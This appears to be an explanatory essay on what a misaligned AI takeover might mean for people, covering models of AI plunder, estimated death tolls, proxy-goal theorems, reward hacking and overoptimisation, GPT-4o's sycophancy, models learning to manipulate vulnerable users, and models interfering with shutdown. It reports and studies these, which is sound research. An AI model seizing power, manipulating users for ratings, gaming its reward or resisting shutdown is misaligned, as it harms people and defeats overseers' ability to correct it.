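If nobody can leave, the AI's interest in future production might still protect people. Should it take everything this year, they will have little reason to produce much next year. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything, s what it gets in each later year if it does so, and T what it gets every year if it takes only a moderate tax. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much next year's zinc matters to the AI compared with this year's. Thompson shows that the AI will tax people and let them keep the rest if

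δ ≥ (S − T) ÷ (S − s).

For example, if S is 100 tonnes, T is 60 and s is 20, the AI holds back as long as it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan. He warns that making AIs short-sighted to stop them seeking power could make them more inclined to plunder.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough for themselves, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance, and it will if it is patient enough to prefer zinc later to whatever it could get by ignoring people now. Thompson concludes that the AI would take everything only if people can't punish it, they can't escape it, and it doesn't care about the future.

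The model shows that great power and a lack of concern for people don't by themselves lead to ruin. But in all these cases the AI wants something people produce. Thompson defends this assumption by appealing to comparative advantage. As with the worker's land, he leaves out the possibility that the AI removes the people and does the work itself.

That possibility changes the effect of patience. Suppose the AI could replace the zinc miners with machines that gave it 90 tonnes a year instead of the 60 it gets in tax, and that building the machines took resources worth 500 tonnes. The AI would build them only if it were patient enough, with δ above about 0.94. Threatening to stop working would then give the people no leverage, and those who withdrew to subsistence farming would still be using land that the AI wanted.

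Thompson also considers an AI that doesn't need human products but harms people as a side effect, and suggests that people might pay it to stop. This would work only if they had something the AI wanted and couldn't take. His argument is therefore most convincing for a period when AIs are powerful but still depend on human labour. That dependence might keep people alive for a time, but it would give the AI no reason to keep them once machines did the work better.

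### How many people would die?

Greenblatt tries to combine considerations like these into an estimate of how many people would die. He assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, and that they have not gained it through deals with humans that they mostly kept. In that case, he expects about 50% of the people now alive to die, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. The 50% is an average over possible futures, including some in which nearly everyone lives and some in which everyone dies.

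He counts some changes to people as deaths, such as rewiring their brains against their will so that they become very different people. Uploading people, which means simulating their brains on a computer, doesn't count as death if they consent. Extinction means that everyone is dead within 300 years as a result of the takeover.

All the figures in this table are conditional on a takeover.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
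|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die; about 30% die on average |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically changed | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5% | about 25% of people die on average |
| All causes together | about 25% | about 50% of people die on average |

The figure for industry depends mostly on whether the AIs have a small motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that they will have at least that, whether from kindness or because someone else would reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to wait, or locked in an industrial race in which none could risk slowing down. They might also never get round to it, as large organisations neglect easy tasks that have little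 to do with their main work. That leaves a chance of about 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70%, that a small motive exists and suffices. He raises this slightly because the AIs might care about people much more, or might not want to expand quickly.

He thinks it's unlikely but possible that an AI would want to kill people. Humans feature so heavily in AI training that a system might end up with strange preferences about them. How many people die in the takeover depends more on how strong the AIs are. A weak AI might need a pandemic to win, or might kill people in a failed attempt, while a very strong one could take control without killing many. Some AIs would also have a reason to keep people alive for a while as allies.

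Christiano thinks fighting is a greater danger than indifference. If AIs take over, he puts the chance of billions of deaths at about 50%, and he thinks the most likely cause is war between powerful AIs. AIs as a whole would lose almost nothing by delaying a few days to spare people, but in a war that delay could determine which AI gets everything. He also thinks weak AIs might carry out threats to make people back down, or kill people because they can't be sure of controlling them otherwise.

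These estimates are very uncertain. Commenting on Soares's essay, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, then cut it to about 20%. The reader who imagined an AI weighing killings against stars puts the chance that AIs would care slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15%. If we use 12% in Greenblatt's calculation instead of 85%, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough drops from about 70% to about 10%. Most people would then probably die from industrial expansion alone, unless the AIs had little desire to expand.

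Levin, replying to Greenblatt, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Levin argues that people would fight back if an AI's industry threatened to boil the oceans, so either they would stop the AI or it would exterminate them to end the threat they posed. Defences also tend to fail suddenly. In an epidemic, hospitals can keep the death rate down until they are overwhelmed, and then it may jump. Similarly, airliner accidents rarely kill about half the passengers, because most crashes kill either almost no one or everyone.

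Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures are not conditional on takeover. Given a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. We get that number if takeovers make up the first two groups and about half of the people die in the second:

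(29 + 4) ÷ 37 ≈ 0.89.

So Levin seems to assume that almost every future with few deaths is one without a takeover. Greenblatt thinks AIs could seize power and leave most people alive, which would explain much of the gap between 89% and 50%. Human coups often kill few people, but their leaders usually need a population to rule, and an AI might not. The comparison with airliners isn't very strong either, because an AI, unlike a crash, might deliberately spare the people it still needed.

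Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. Their claim is conditional on people rushing to build smarter-than-human AI, not on AI takeover as Greenblatt's 25% is.

### Help from far away

Greenblatt's 85% estimate depends more on outside rewards than on kindness. An AI might keep some people, or recordings of their brains, because it expects to meet aliens who would trade something to have humans alive. People whose own future had gone well could also simulate AIs that believe they have just defeated humanity, and reward the merciful ones. An AI that had really won might then spare people in case it was in such a simulation. Some writers also think an AI could cooperate with distant agents it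 would never meet, because agents that reason the same way would tend to make the same choice.

Soares thinks the idea of cooperating with agents one never meets is confused, though he grants that an AI might plausibly sell brain recordings to aliens. Most people would call it death if an AI destroyed their bodies and sold the recordings. The doubtful reader of Greenblatt's notes adds that the aliens would have to be kind in an unusual way, minding the loss of humans in particular even if they could have a trillion other happy beings instead. Greenblatt replies that only a tiny fraction of powerful beings would have to care, because keeping us alive would take so few resources. Nobody has any evidence about what such beings would want, so these arguments are a poor basis for an estimate as high as 85%.

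### Living on a small share

A small share of the universe could be a great deal by human standards. If the energy from a single star like the Sun were divided among eight billion people, each person would have more than 2,000 times what all of humanity uses today. People with that much energy and the freedom to use it could live very well.

But an AI that cared about us only slightly might not preserve Earth. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the planet would take more of an AI's resources than keeping people alive in shelters, and that keeping them only as uploads might take less than shelters would. An AI that cared just enough to save human lives might boil the oceans and put everyone in a shelter. It might also care about the people who already exist without caring whether there are any more. It could then let them live out their natural lives but prevent them from having children, so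 that humanity would die out without the AI killing anybody.

Even in the best of these futures, people would be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because AIs would decide what happened to nearly everything beyond the human share. Bostrom would probably call this an existential catastrophe if humanity could never recover its wider prospects. One of Soares's critics argues that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, but Soares thinks they would change their minds if they reflected on it.

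People's safety would also depend on the AI's continued goodwill, because they would have no way to make it keep leaving them a share. The AI would give up the most by sparing them early on, while its industry was growing on Earth. Once it had spread to other stars, it would lose almost nothing by leaving them the Sun, so people who survived the first few years might be fairly safe.

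## What happens when a goal captures only part of what people value?

Developers are more likely to give a superintelligence a goal that people welcome, such as making them happy or curing their diseases, than the goal of filling the world with paperclips. But people care about many things, and an AI that pursued one of them without limit might sacrifice the rest.

### Smiles and tumours

In one of Bostrom's examples, programmers tell a superintelligence to make us smile, and it paralyses our facial muscles so that we never stop. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, meaning that the AI satisfies its goal in a way its programmers never intended. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his book, observes that this kind of disaster can happen only after someone has succeeded in building an extraordinarily capable machine.

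If an AI's goal is to make us smile, forbidding it to touch our faces wouldn't help much. An essay published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, recounts Bostrom's examples of what the AI could do instead. It could stimulate the part of the brain that controls the facial muscles. If the programmers change the goal to making us happy, the AI could put electrodes in our pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Each new rule closes one loophole, but there may be others that no human can think of in advance.

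Bostrom's AI was meant to make people happy, but it meets its goal by paralysing their faces into smiles, which no longer have anything to do with happiness. Russell's AI gives everyone tumours to find a cancer cure sooner. It might really find the cure its makers wanted, but it would sacrifice everything its goal left out.

Both stories assume that the words of a request become the AI's fixed and complete final goal. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagined a programmer who must turn happiness into a utility function, and he expected similar difficulties with justice, freedom or democracy. The AI in his story follows what the programmers wrote, even if it knows they meant something else.

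People don't give language models their goals in this way, which is partly why GPT-4o could turn down the tumour plan. Thorstad accepts that goals might go badly wrong if programmers had to hard-code them as simple instructions, but he sees no reason to assume a superintelligence would need its goals hard-coded. Its goals could still be incomplete, because the scores developers use in training can leave out things people value.

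### Twelve units and three goods

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when it is disastrous for a goal to omit something people value. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy goal that counts only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as it can.

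Imagine a town with twelve units of resources to divide among health, housing and friendship. Its welfare is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts:

W = ln(health) + ln(housing) + ln(friendship)

With logarithms, the first small amount of a good adds much more welfare than the last. An equal split gives the town its highest possible welfare, 3 × ln 4, or about 4.16. But friendship is hard to measure, so the town's AI uses a proxy that counts only health and housing.

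| Friendship | Health and housing, each | Proxy | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 0.1 | 5.95 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| 0.01 | 5.995 | 3.58 | −1.02 |
| 0.001 | 5.9995 | 3.58 | −3.32 |

The AI gains less from each further cut to friendship, but it always gains something. Cutting friendship from 0.01 units to 0.001 raises the AI's proxy by only about 0.0015 and lowers welfare by 2.3. The proxy cannot exceed 2 × ln 6, or about 3.58, while welfare can keep falling as long as any friendship is left to cut.

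The early results might look excellent. If the town had started with ten units of friendship and one each of health and housing, its welfare would have been 2.30. The AI would first have raised this to 4.16 by moving resources where people needed them, then lowered it by continuing in the same direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar rise and fall in a model of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but can include only two of these in the proxy. Whichever two they choose, the website eventually does more harm than good.

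### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into some final state, every attribute missing from the proxy falls to its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could give up some of it to get more of something the proxy includes. This may not be a disaster, because those minimums might be high enough for people to live well.

Their main theorem adds two conditions. First, for any chosen level of welfare, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a world that is either impossible or below that level. (Mathematically, the set of feasible worlds with at least that much welfare must be compact.) Given some technical assumptions, this holds if each attribute matters less and less, per unit of resources, as people get more of it. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall low enough. When both conditions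 hold, pursuing the proxy eventually pushes welfare below the chosen level and keeps it there.

How much the town loses by ignoring friendship depends heavily on the shape of its welfare function. If welfare were the total number of units, an outcome of six, six and none would be as good as four of each, and ignoring friendship would do no harm. If welfare were the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, losing all friendship would lower it from 6 to about 4.9, a loss of less than a fifth. Adding logarithms ranks outcomes exactly as multiplying the amounts would, so the logarithmic town resembles Moorhouse and MacAskill's formula, in which losing all of one good ruins the whole.

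The outcome also depends on how low each good can fall. If the AI could never reduce friendship below one unit, the town would end at 3.41, which is worse than an equal split but not catastrophic. A reviewer for NeurIPS, where the paper appeared, put the theorem roughly as follows: an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some region of the possible worlds is arbitrarily bad. Such a region seems easy to find for human beings, since many of the things we need to stay alive can fall to zero.

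In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in a philosophy journal), Neth objects that the compactness condition rules out any view that puts a limit on how bad things can get. On the view that nothing is worse than everyone's death, for example, welfare could not fall without limit, but an AI could still destroy all of it.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which allows for such a limit. It holds if some good missing from the proxy is now above its floor, and every possible world with that good at its floor is worse than the present one. When it holds, pursuing the proxy to the end leaves people worse off than they started. A town with a floor of one unit of friendship meets this condition if it begins with an equal split, because its welfare drops from 4.16 to 3.41. It doesn't meet the condition if it begins with ten units of friendship and one of everything else, because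 the AI then raises its welfare from 2.30 to 3.41.

Actual Balance seems very plausible for the actual world and for goods like freedom or friendship. But Neth's argument, like the theorem, concerns only where optimisation ends. It doesn't show how long the decline would take or whether people would have time to notice.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) points out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument doesn't rely on instrumental convergence. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot can already rearrange everything people value, so it doesn't need to seek power. We would still have to explain how a real AI came to control so much. Perhaps people handed over the resources after seeing the early results.

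### Goodhart's law

Unlike the town's AI, Bostrom's machine pursues smiles, which tend to accompany happiness but which people never valued much for their own sake. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when someone uses them for control. Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

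David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both describe them. For example, a city council that wants happier residents might count the smiles on its street cameras.

- Regressional: the measure and the goal go together only imperfectly. The district with the most smiles is probably a happy one, but it may also have more people who smile easily, so it is likely to be less happy than its count suggests.
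- Extremal: the relationship breaks down outside the usual range. People who smile fifty times a day may be happier than people who smile five times, but someone who can't stop smiling probably needs a doctor.
- Causal: changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Happiness makes people smile, but signs telling them to smile for the cameras won't make them happy.
- Adversarial: someone games the measure. If funding depends on the count, a district might pay its residents to grin.

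Regressional failure is fairly mild on its own. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus a random error, and both follow normal distributions. If V is the variance of the true value and E the variance of the error, then on average a fraction

V ÷ (V + E)

of any extra score is a real improvement. If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real. The council will be disappointed, but it should still pick the highest score.

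The outcome depends heavily on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple sum of value and error with other distributions. If huge errors are common enough compared with huge true values, then among the highest scores, true value falls as the score rises. A council comparing a dozen districts by their smiles will probably choose a reasonably happy one. If it could search every possible arrangement of the city, it might choose one in which all the cameras faced a toothpaste advertisement. A superintelligence would be much better than the council at such a search, so it would be more likely to find the largest errors in its goal.

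### Measuring the damage

Many developers train chatbots with a reward model, a separate neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising but the answers get worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, they used one large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised language models to score well on the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the large model's scores for the answers rose at first and later fell.

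One of their methods, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gain in the gold score then follows

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and has vanished by the time d is twice as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after choosing from up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline. Larger language models didn't over-optimise noticeably more than smaller ones, which is mildly reassuring about more capable systems, although the experiment compared only two sizes.

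*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports much the same pattern for training methods that don't use a separate reward model. New human feedback can help, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that each further round of retraining the reward model helps less.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the experiment with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

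√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the developers let the model move from its starting point. Moving further helps only until K reaches about log M. After that, the developers need more data, and the logarithm makes data a very slow remedy. Doubling the improvement requires log M to be four times as large, so if a thousand comparisons supported some gain, twice that gain would take about a trillion.

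In these experiments one AI model stands in for human judgement, so they provide little evidence about how people would fare. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used a proxy reward to train a model for legal reasoning and tested it on questions with right and wrong answers. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers also sounded more like a lawyer's, with more citations and legal jargon, and were 86 words longer on average.

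Laws can also fail to capture everything people value. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models trained by trial and error learned to exploit gaps in written regulations because doing so earned more reward, even though no one told them to look for loopholes. A superintelligence that obeyed every law might therefore still do a lot of harm that lawmakers did not foresee.

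### The flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it too eager to please. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also believed that users' feedback had probably made the problem worse by favouring agreeable answers. Suppose a woman asks whether to quit her job and sell candles. She may well press thumbs-up if the model calls the plan brilliant. She won't find out for months whether the advice was any good, and by then she is unlikely to change her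 rating.

OpenAI's checks had a similar weakness. The update did well in the company's tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

The update changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the buttons. Neth cites more controlled evidence from Marcus Williams and colleagues (2025), who trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else, which would make the problem hard to spot in an average rating.

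The GPT-4o case is minor compared with the futures that Bostrom and Russell describe. People were able to correct it within days because the flattery was obvious and the model could not prevent its own withdrawal.

### Ways to avoid the theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot has a fixed, incomplete goal and pursues it as far as it can, sacrificing everything the goal leaves out. Their conclusion may not follow if any one part of that description changes.

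An AI that inferred what people meant would have a more complete goal. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people drawing up contracts, who can't specify everything either. A contract with a decorator doesn't need to forbid painting over the windows, because any decorator knows that the customer wants to see out. Language models are already quite good at filling such gaps, but developers would still have to train the AI to act on what people meant. GPT-4o could presumably have described honest advice well even while it was telling people what they wanted to hear. Developers would also need some way to measure whether the AI was doing what people meant, and if they used people's approval, they could end up with another AI that flatters people.

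Russell has proposed building machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour, so that they don't treat one incomplete proxy as everything people value. In the town with twelve units, suppose the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that friendship matters as much as health and housing, and a 90% chance that it doesn't matter at all. To maximise expected welfare, it leaves about 0.57 units of friendship, and the town's welfare is 2.93. If it thinks the chance that friendship matters is only 1%, it leaves 0.06 units, and welfare is 0.76.

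Even slight doubt therefore prevents an unlimited loss, because the AI considers how bad it would be to run out of something that might matter. But doubt protects a value only if the AI thinks that value might matter. If it were certain that friendship didn't matter, it would behave exactly like the original robot. It could also become wrongly confident by learning from misleading behaviour, such as the ratings people give to flattery.

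Another approach is to optimise less hard, so that the AI stops before the worst part of the decline. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for moving too far from the original model acted much like stopping early. If the town's AI had stopped with one unit of friendship left, welfare would have been 3.41. It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy is still rising when true value starts to fall. Aouad and colleagues' formula gives some guidance for the kind of training it covers, but nobody has a similar formula for an AI that manages a town.

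Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that must leave every attribute outside its proxy unchanged. If the town's AI had to keep friendship at four units, it could raise its proxy only by improving health or housing without reducing friendship. This prevents the harmful trade, but the AI would have to recognise everything people care about to leave it unchanged, and developers who could list all of that would have little need for a proxy.

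People could instead keep correcting the goal, so that no single proxy was in force for long. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work if people keep resetting the proxy to the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources. If value is logarithmic in each attribute, a small increase is worth its size divided by the amount people already have. When friendship is down to 0.01, a little more of it is worth about six hundred times as much as the same amount of health, so anyone who could see this would have changed the proxy long before then.

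Their proof assumes that the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. Without the first assumption, the robot might destroy a huge amount of friendship for a tiny gain in health before anyone could respond, and the safest policy would be to turn it off immediately. A superintelligence might well change the world too quickly to meet the second assumption.

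Neth adds that we use proxies because we can't measure everything that matters, but we would need those measurements to choose the right new proxy each time. He suggests a more modest policy of stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse and then trying a better proxy. People would need only a rough sense of whether life was improving, though even that might come too late if the harm took years to appear.

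The AI would also have to let people stop it, but some language models have already interfered with attempts to shut them down. Neth still thinks making AI systems accept being switched off is arguably easier than finding the right proxy for every situation.

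## Could people be kept safe and content without flourishing?

People want to be safe and happy, so a superintelligence that kept them that way would serve them much better than one that maximized the number of smiles. But many writers have worried about machines that look after us too well. They have imagined guardians that forbid every risk, preserves where people live like well-kept animals, and machines that supply endless pleasure or the illusion of success.

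### A guardian that forbids risk

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids come to a small town to serve people and guard them from harm. They take over driving and cooking, because cars and kitchen knives can hurt people, and they stop dangerous sports and scientific research. A girl gives up the violin because she will never play as well as the machines. If people remain unhappy, the humanoids operate on their brains. The humanoids' inventor, who has tried to destroy them, wakes from his operation cheerful and no longer believes that he invented them. The main character, Underhill, is terrified that he will be next, so he assures his humanoid that he is perfectly happy.

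Underhill is frightened and has nothing to do, so hardly any account of wellbeing would call his life good. The inventor is a harder case. Hedonists would have to say that the operation did him good, since he was desperate before it and is cheerful now. A desire theorist's answer depends on whether his lifelong wish to free people from the humanoids still counts after they have removed it. An objective list theorist would count the loss of his autonomy and his knowledge of his own past as bad for him, however cheerful he is.

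### A preserve

An AI with only a slight concern for people might set aside some land for them and use the rest of the planet for its own goals. People there could farm, marry, quarrel and climb mountains much as they do now, but the AI would decide where the borders were, how many people could live there and which technologies they could have.

Zoos give some idea of what good keepers can achieve. In 2016, Morgane Tidière and colleagues found that 84% of the 59 mammal species they studied lived longer in zoos than in the wild. But in 2008, Ros Clubb and colleagues reported a median lifespan of about 17 years for female African elephants in European zoos, compared with 56 years in Kenya's Amboseli National Park, excluding deaths caused by people. Clubb and Georgia Mason had also found that the carnivores that roam furthest in the wild show the most signs of stress in captivity.

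A superintelligence would presumably understand people far better than zookeepers understand elephants. But some human desires are hard to satisfy in any kind of captivity, such as the desire to explore, have a large family or have a say in how the world is run.

Still, a preserve could offer most of what objective list theorists value. Its inhabitants could have real friends, make real discoveries and take risks that the humanoids would never allow. They would mainly lose power, because the AI could change the rules at any time. Bales mentions an argument by Robert Sparrow that we should want to avoid this kind of domination even if the AI never uses its power.

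### The experience machine

Nozick described his experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain and have whatever experiences you chose beforehand, such as writing a great novel. While there, you think it is all really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

Nozick thought we would refuse because we want to do things, not just feel as if we had done them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and he thought someone floating in a tank was neither brave nor kind. The machine would also confine us to a world made by people, with no contact with any deeper reality. If he is right that we have good reason to refuse, something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

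One reply is that people refuse because they dislike giving up the life they know. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. Of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. So attachment to a familiar life seems to explain part of our reluctance to plug in. But more than half of the second group would leave a familiar life for an unknown one, with no promise that it would be more pleasant, presumably because many of them cared about reality.

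Hedonists can also reply that what we want isn't always what is good for us. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that we came to want real success because pursuing it usually makes us happy, so the desire may persist even when an illusion would make us happier. This explains how hedonism could be true even if nearly everyone refused the machine. But it doesn't give those who refuse much reason to change their minds, since a desire can be worth having whatever its origin.

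If hedonism is true, the tank could be the best of the three lives. A desire theorist would say a man who wants to write a great novel has failed if he only believes he has written one. An objective list theorist would add that he has no real achievements and that his friends in the tank don't exist. But a superintelligence could connect people in a shared virtual world. David Chalmers argued in *Reality+* (2022) that people could live meaningful lives in such a world, because they would make real choices and meet real people. If he is right, they would lose much less than people in Nozick's tanks.

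### Why would an AI restrict people?

An AI might restrict people in order to protect them. Suppose a parachute jump carries a one in 100,000 chance of death. For someone with 50 years left to live, the expected loss is

50 years ÷ 100,000 ≈ 4.4 hours.

Many people would accept some risk of death for a jump they would remember all their lives, and a guardian that gave proper weight to enjoyment would let them. A guardian that counted only years of life would forbid the jump, along with cycling and swimming in the sea, because it would give enjoyment no weight against the risk.

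Even a guardian that valued enjoyment might become stricter as medicine improved. If people could expect to live another 10,000 years, a parachute jump with today's risk would shorten their expected life by more than five weeks. But a guardian that cared about jumping as well as survival could design a better parachute, so it might have few reasons to forbid anything.

An AI might also restrict people to stop them from building a rival, whether or not it cared about them. Most people would hardly notice a ban on advanced chips. But if researchers found ways to build a superintelligence with ordinary equipment, the AI might have to ban much more, and the result could be what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation.

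An AI might also restrict people to keep a measure of their welfare high. If its goal were to raise the average answer when people rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, it could cure their diseases, but it could also hide better lives from them, steer them away from ambitions that might end in disappointment, or frighten them into saying 10, as the humanoids frighten Underhill. Bales points out that AI systems could influence civilisation by shaping what people believe and want. People who wanted only what the AI gave them would report a very high score.

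A future controlled by AI could be far worse than any of these. Researchers use the term "s-risk", short for suffering risk, for the possibility of much more suffering than Earth has ever seen. An AI might cause such suffering as a by-product, for example by running vast numbers of conscious digital workers without caring how they felt. It might also cause suffering deliberately, if a sadistic ruler controlled it or if it tried to win a conflict by threatening to torture beings its rival cared about. The argument about digital workers assumes that computers can be conscious, which nobody knows how to test. An AI that was merely indifferent to people would also have no reason to torment them. But the amount of suffering could be so large that some researchers prioritize preventing it, even if they think extinction is more likely.

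### When nothing needs doing

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy lists loss of meaning as a risk of superintelligence, alongside extinction and mass suffering. He calls it "ikigai risk", after a Japanese word for what makes life worth living. He thinks it isn't obvious what people could contribute if machines could do every job and were more creative than we are.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that everything has gone well, with machines doing all the work and people sharing the proceeds and having plenty of free time. He argues that more than jobs would become redundant. People exercise partly to stay healthy, but a pill could do that. They study to gain knowledge that a machine might put straight into their brains. They might even hesitate to bring up their own children if a robot would do it better. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy, in contrast to the shallow redundancy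 of losing a job.

Bostrom thinks a great deal would remain. People could feel intense pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they use clubs to get a ball into a hole instead of carrying it there. And some purposes depend on who does the thing. If your daughter wants you at her concert, a robot can't go in your place. People who could adjust their own brains might even be able to cure boredom, although adjusting a brain never to be bored sounds uncomfortably like the humanoids' surgery.

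The evidence on unemployment seems at first to support Yampolskiy. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined hundreds of studies in 2009 and found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people, compared with 16% of those with jobs. After the factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, people had far more time to read but borrowed only about half as many books from the library.

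But unemployed people lose income and status as well as work. Paul and Moser found smaller effects in countries with better unemployment protection. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) followed long-term unemployed Germans as they reached retirement. Their daily lives hardly changed, but they became considerably more satisfied. They seem to have suffered less from having no work than from being expected to work. If nobody had to work, that source of unhappiness might disappear.

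Retirement does most people little harm. In a 2007 study of American retirees, Mo Wang found that about 70% had much the same wellbeing as before, and about 25% saw it fall and then recover. But Marissa Sharif, Cassie Mogilner and Hal Hershfield reported in 2021 that Americans' wellbeing rose with free time up to about two hours a day and began to fall after about five. In their experiments, long stretches of free time did less harm when people imagined spending them with others or on something productive.

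Chess suggests that people can keep enjoying a skill after machines surpass them at it. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and twenty-five years later the largest chess website had more than 100 million members. The girl in Williamson's story might have kept up the violin if she had had an orchestra to play in.

All of this evidence comes from a world in which people still need one another's help. Retired people often look after grandchildren or sit on committees, and many can look back on a career. Still, the studies suggest that a life without paid work need not be empty if people have company and something they want to do. A protective AI could provide both, or it could take both away, as the humanoids do.

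### What chatbots do to their users

Hundreds of millions of people already take advice from chatbots, so researchers can study whether this weakens their control over their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. It looked for conversations that might lead people to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. For example, a man might have Claude write all his messages to his girlfriend, then send them unchanged himself.

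Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had a hundred million conversations a day would produce 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm in even fewer conversations. In 0.018%, people seemed to have acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted.

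People gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least a moderate risk. They gave one much less often when they knew they had acted against their values, but by then the advice had already harmed them. People who had come to believe something false still rated the conversation highly. Training on such ratings could therefore make a chatbot worse for its users, as OpenAI thinks it probably did with GPT-4o.

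The study covered only one company's chatbot, and some of its authors work for that company. The researchers couldn't follow people from one conversation to the next, so they probably missed many regrets. They also didn't count losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars when you have GPS, as disempowering in itself. The study is therefore a poor guide to incapacitation in Bales's sense, which concerns what people are still able to do.

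*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 models supported people's control over their own lives. Each model received 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours, and another AI model marked the responses. Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for respecting users' unusual values. When a simulated user asked a model to make a major life decision, the model typically hesitated but still made a recommendation.

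Newer models didn't always score higher. Several Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for declining to act as a user's partner or other close companion, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Some would dispute that declining supports a lonely person's agency, and Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as targets. But the results give little reason to expect that support for human agency will improve automatically as models become more capable.

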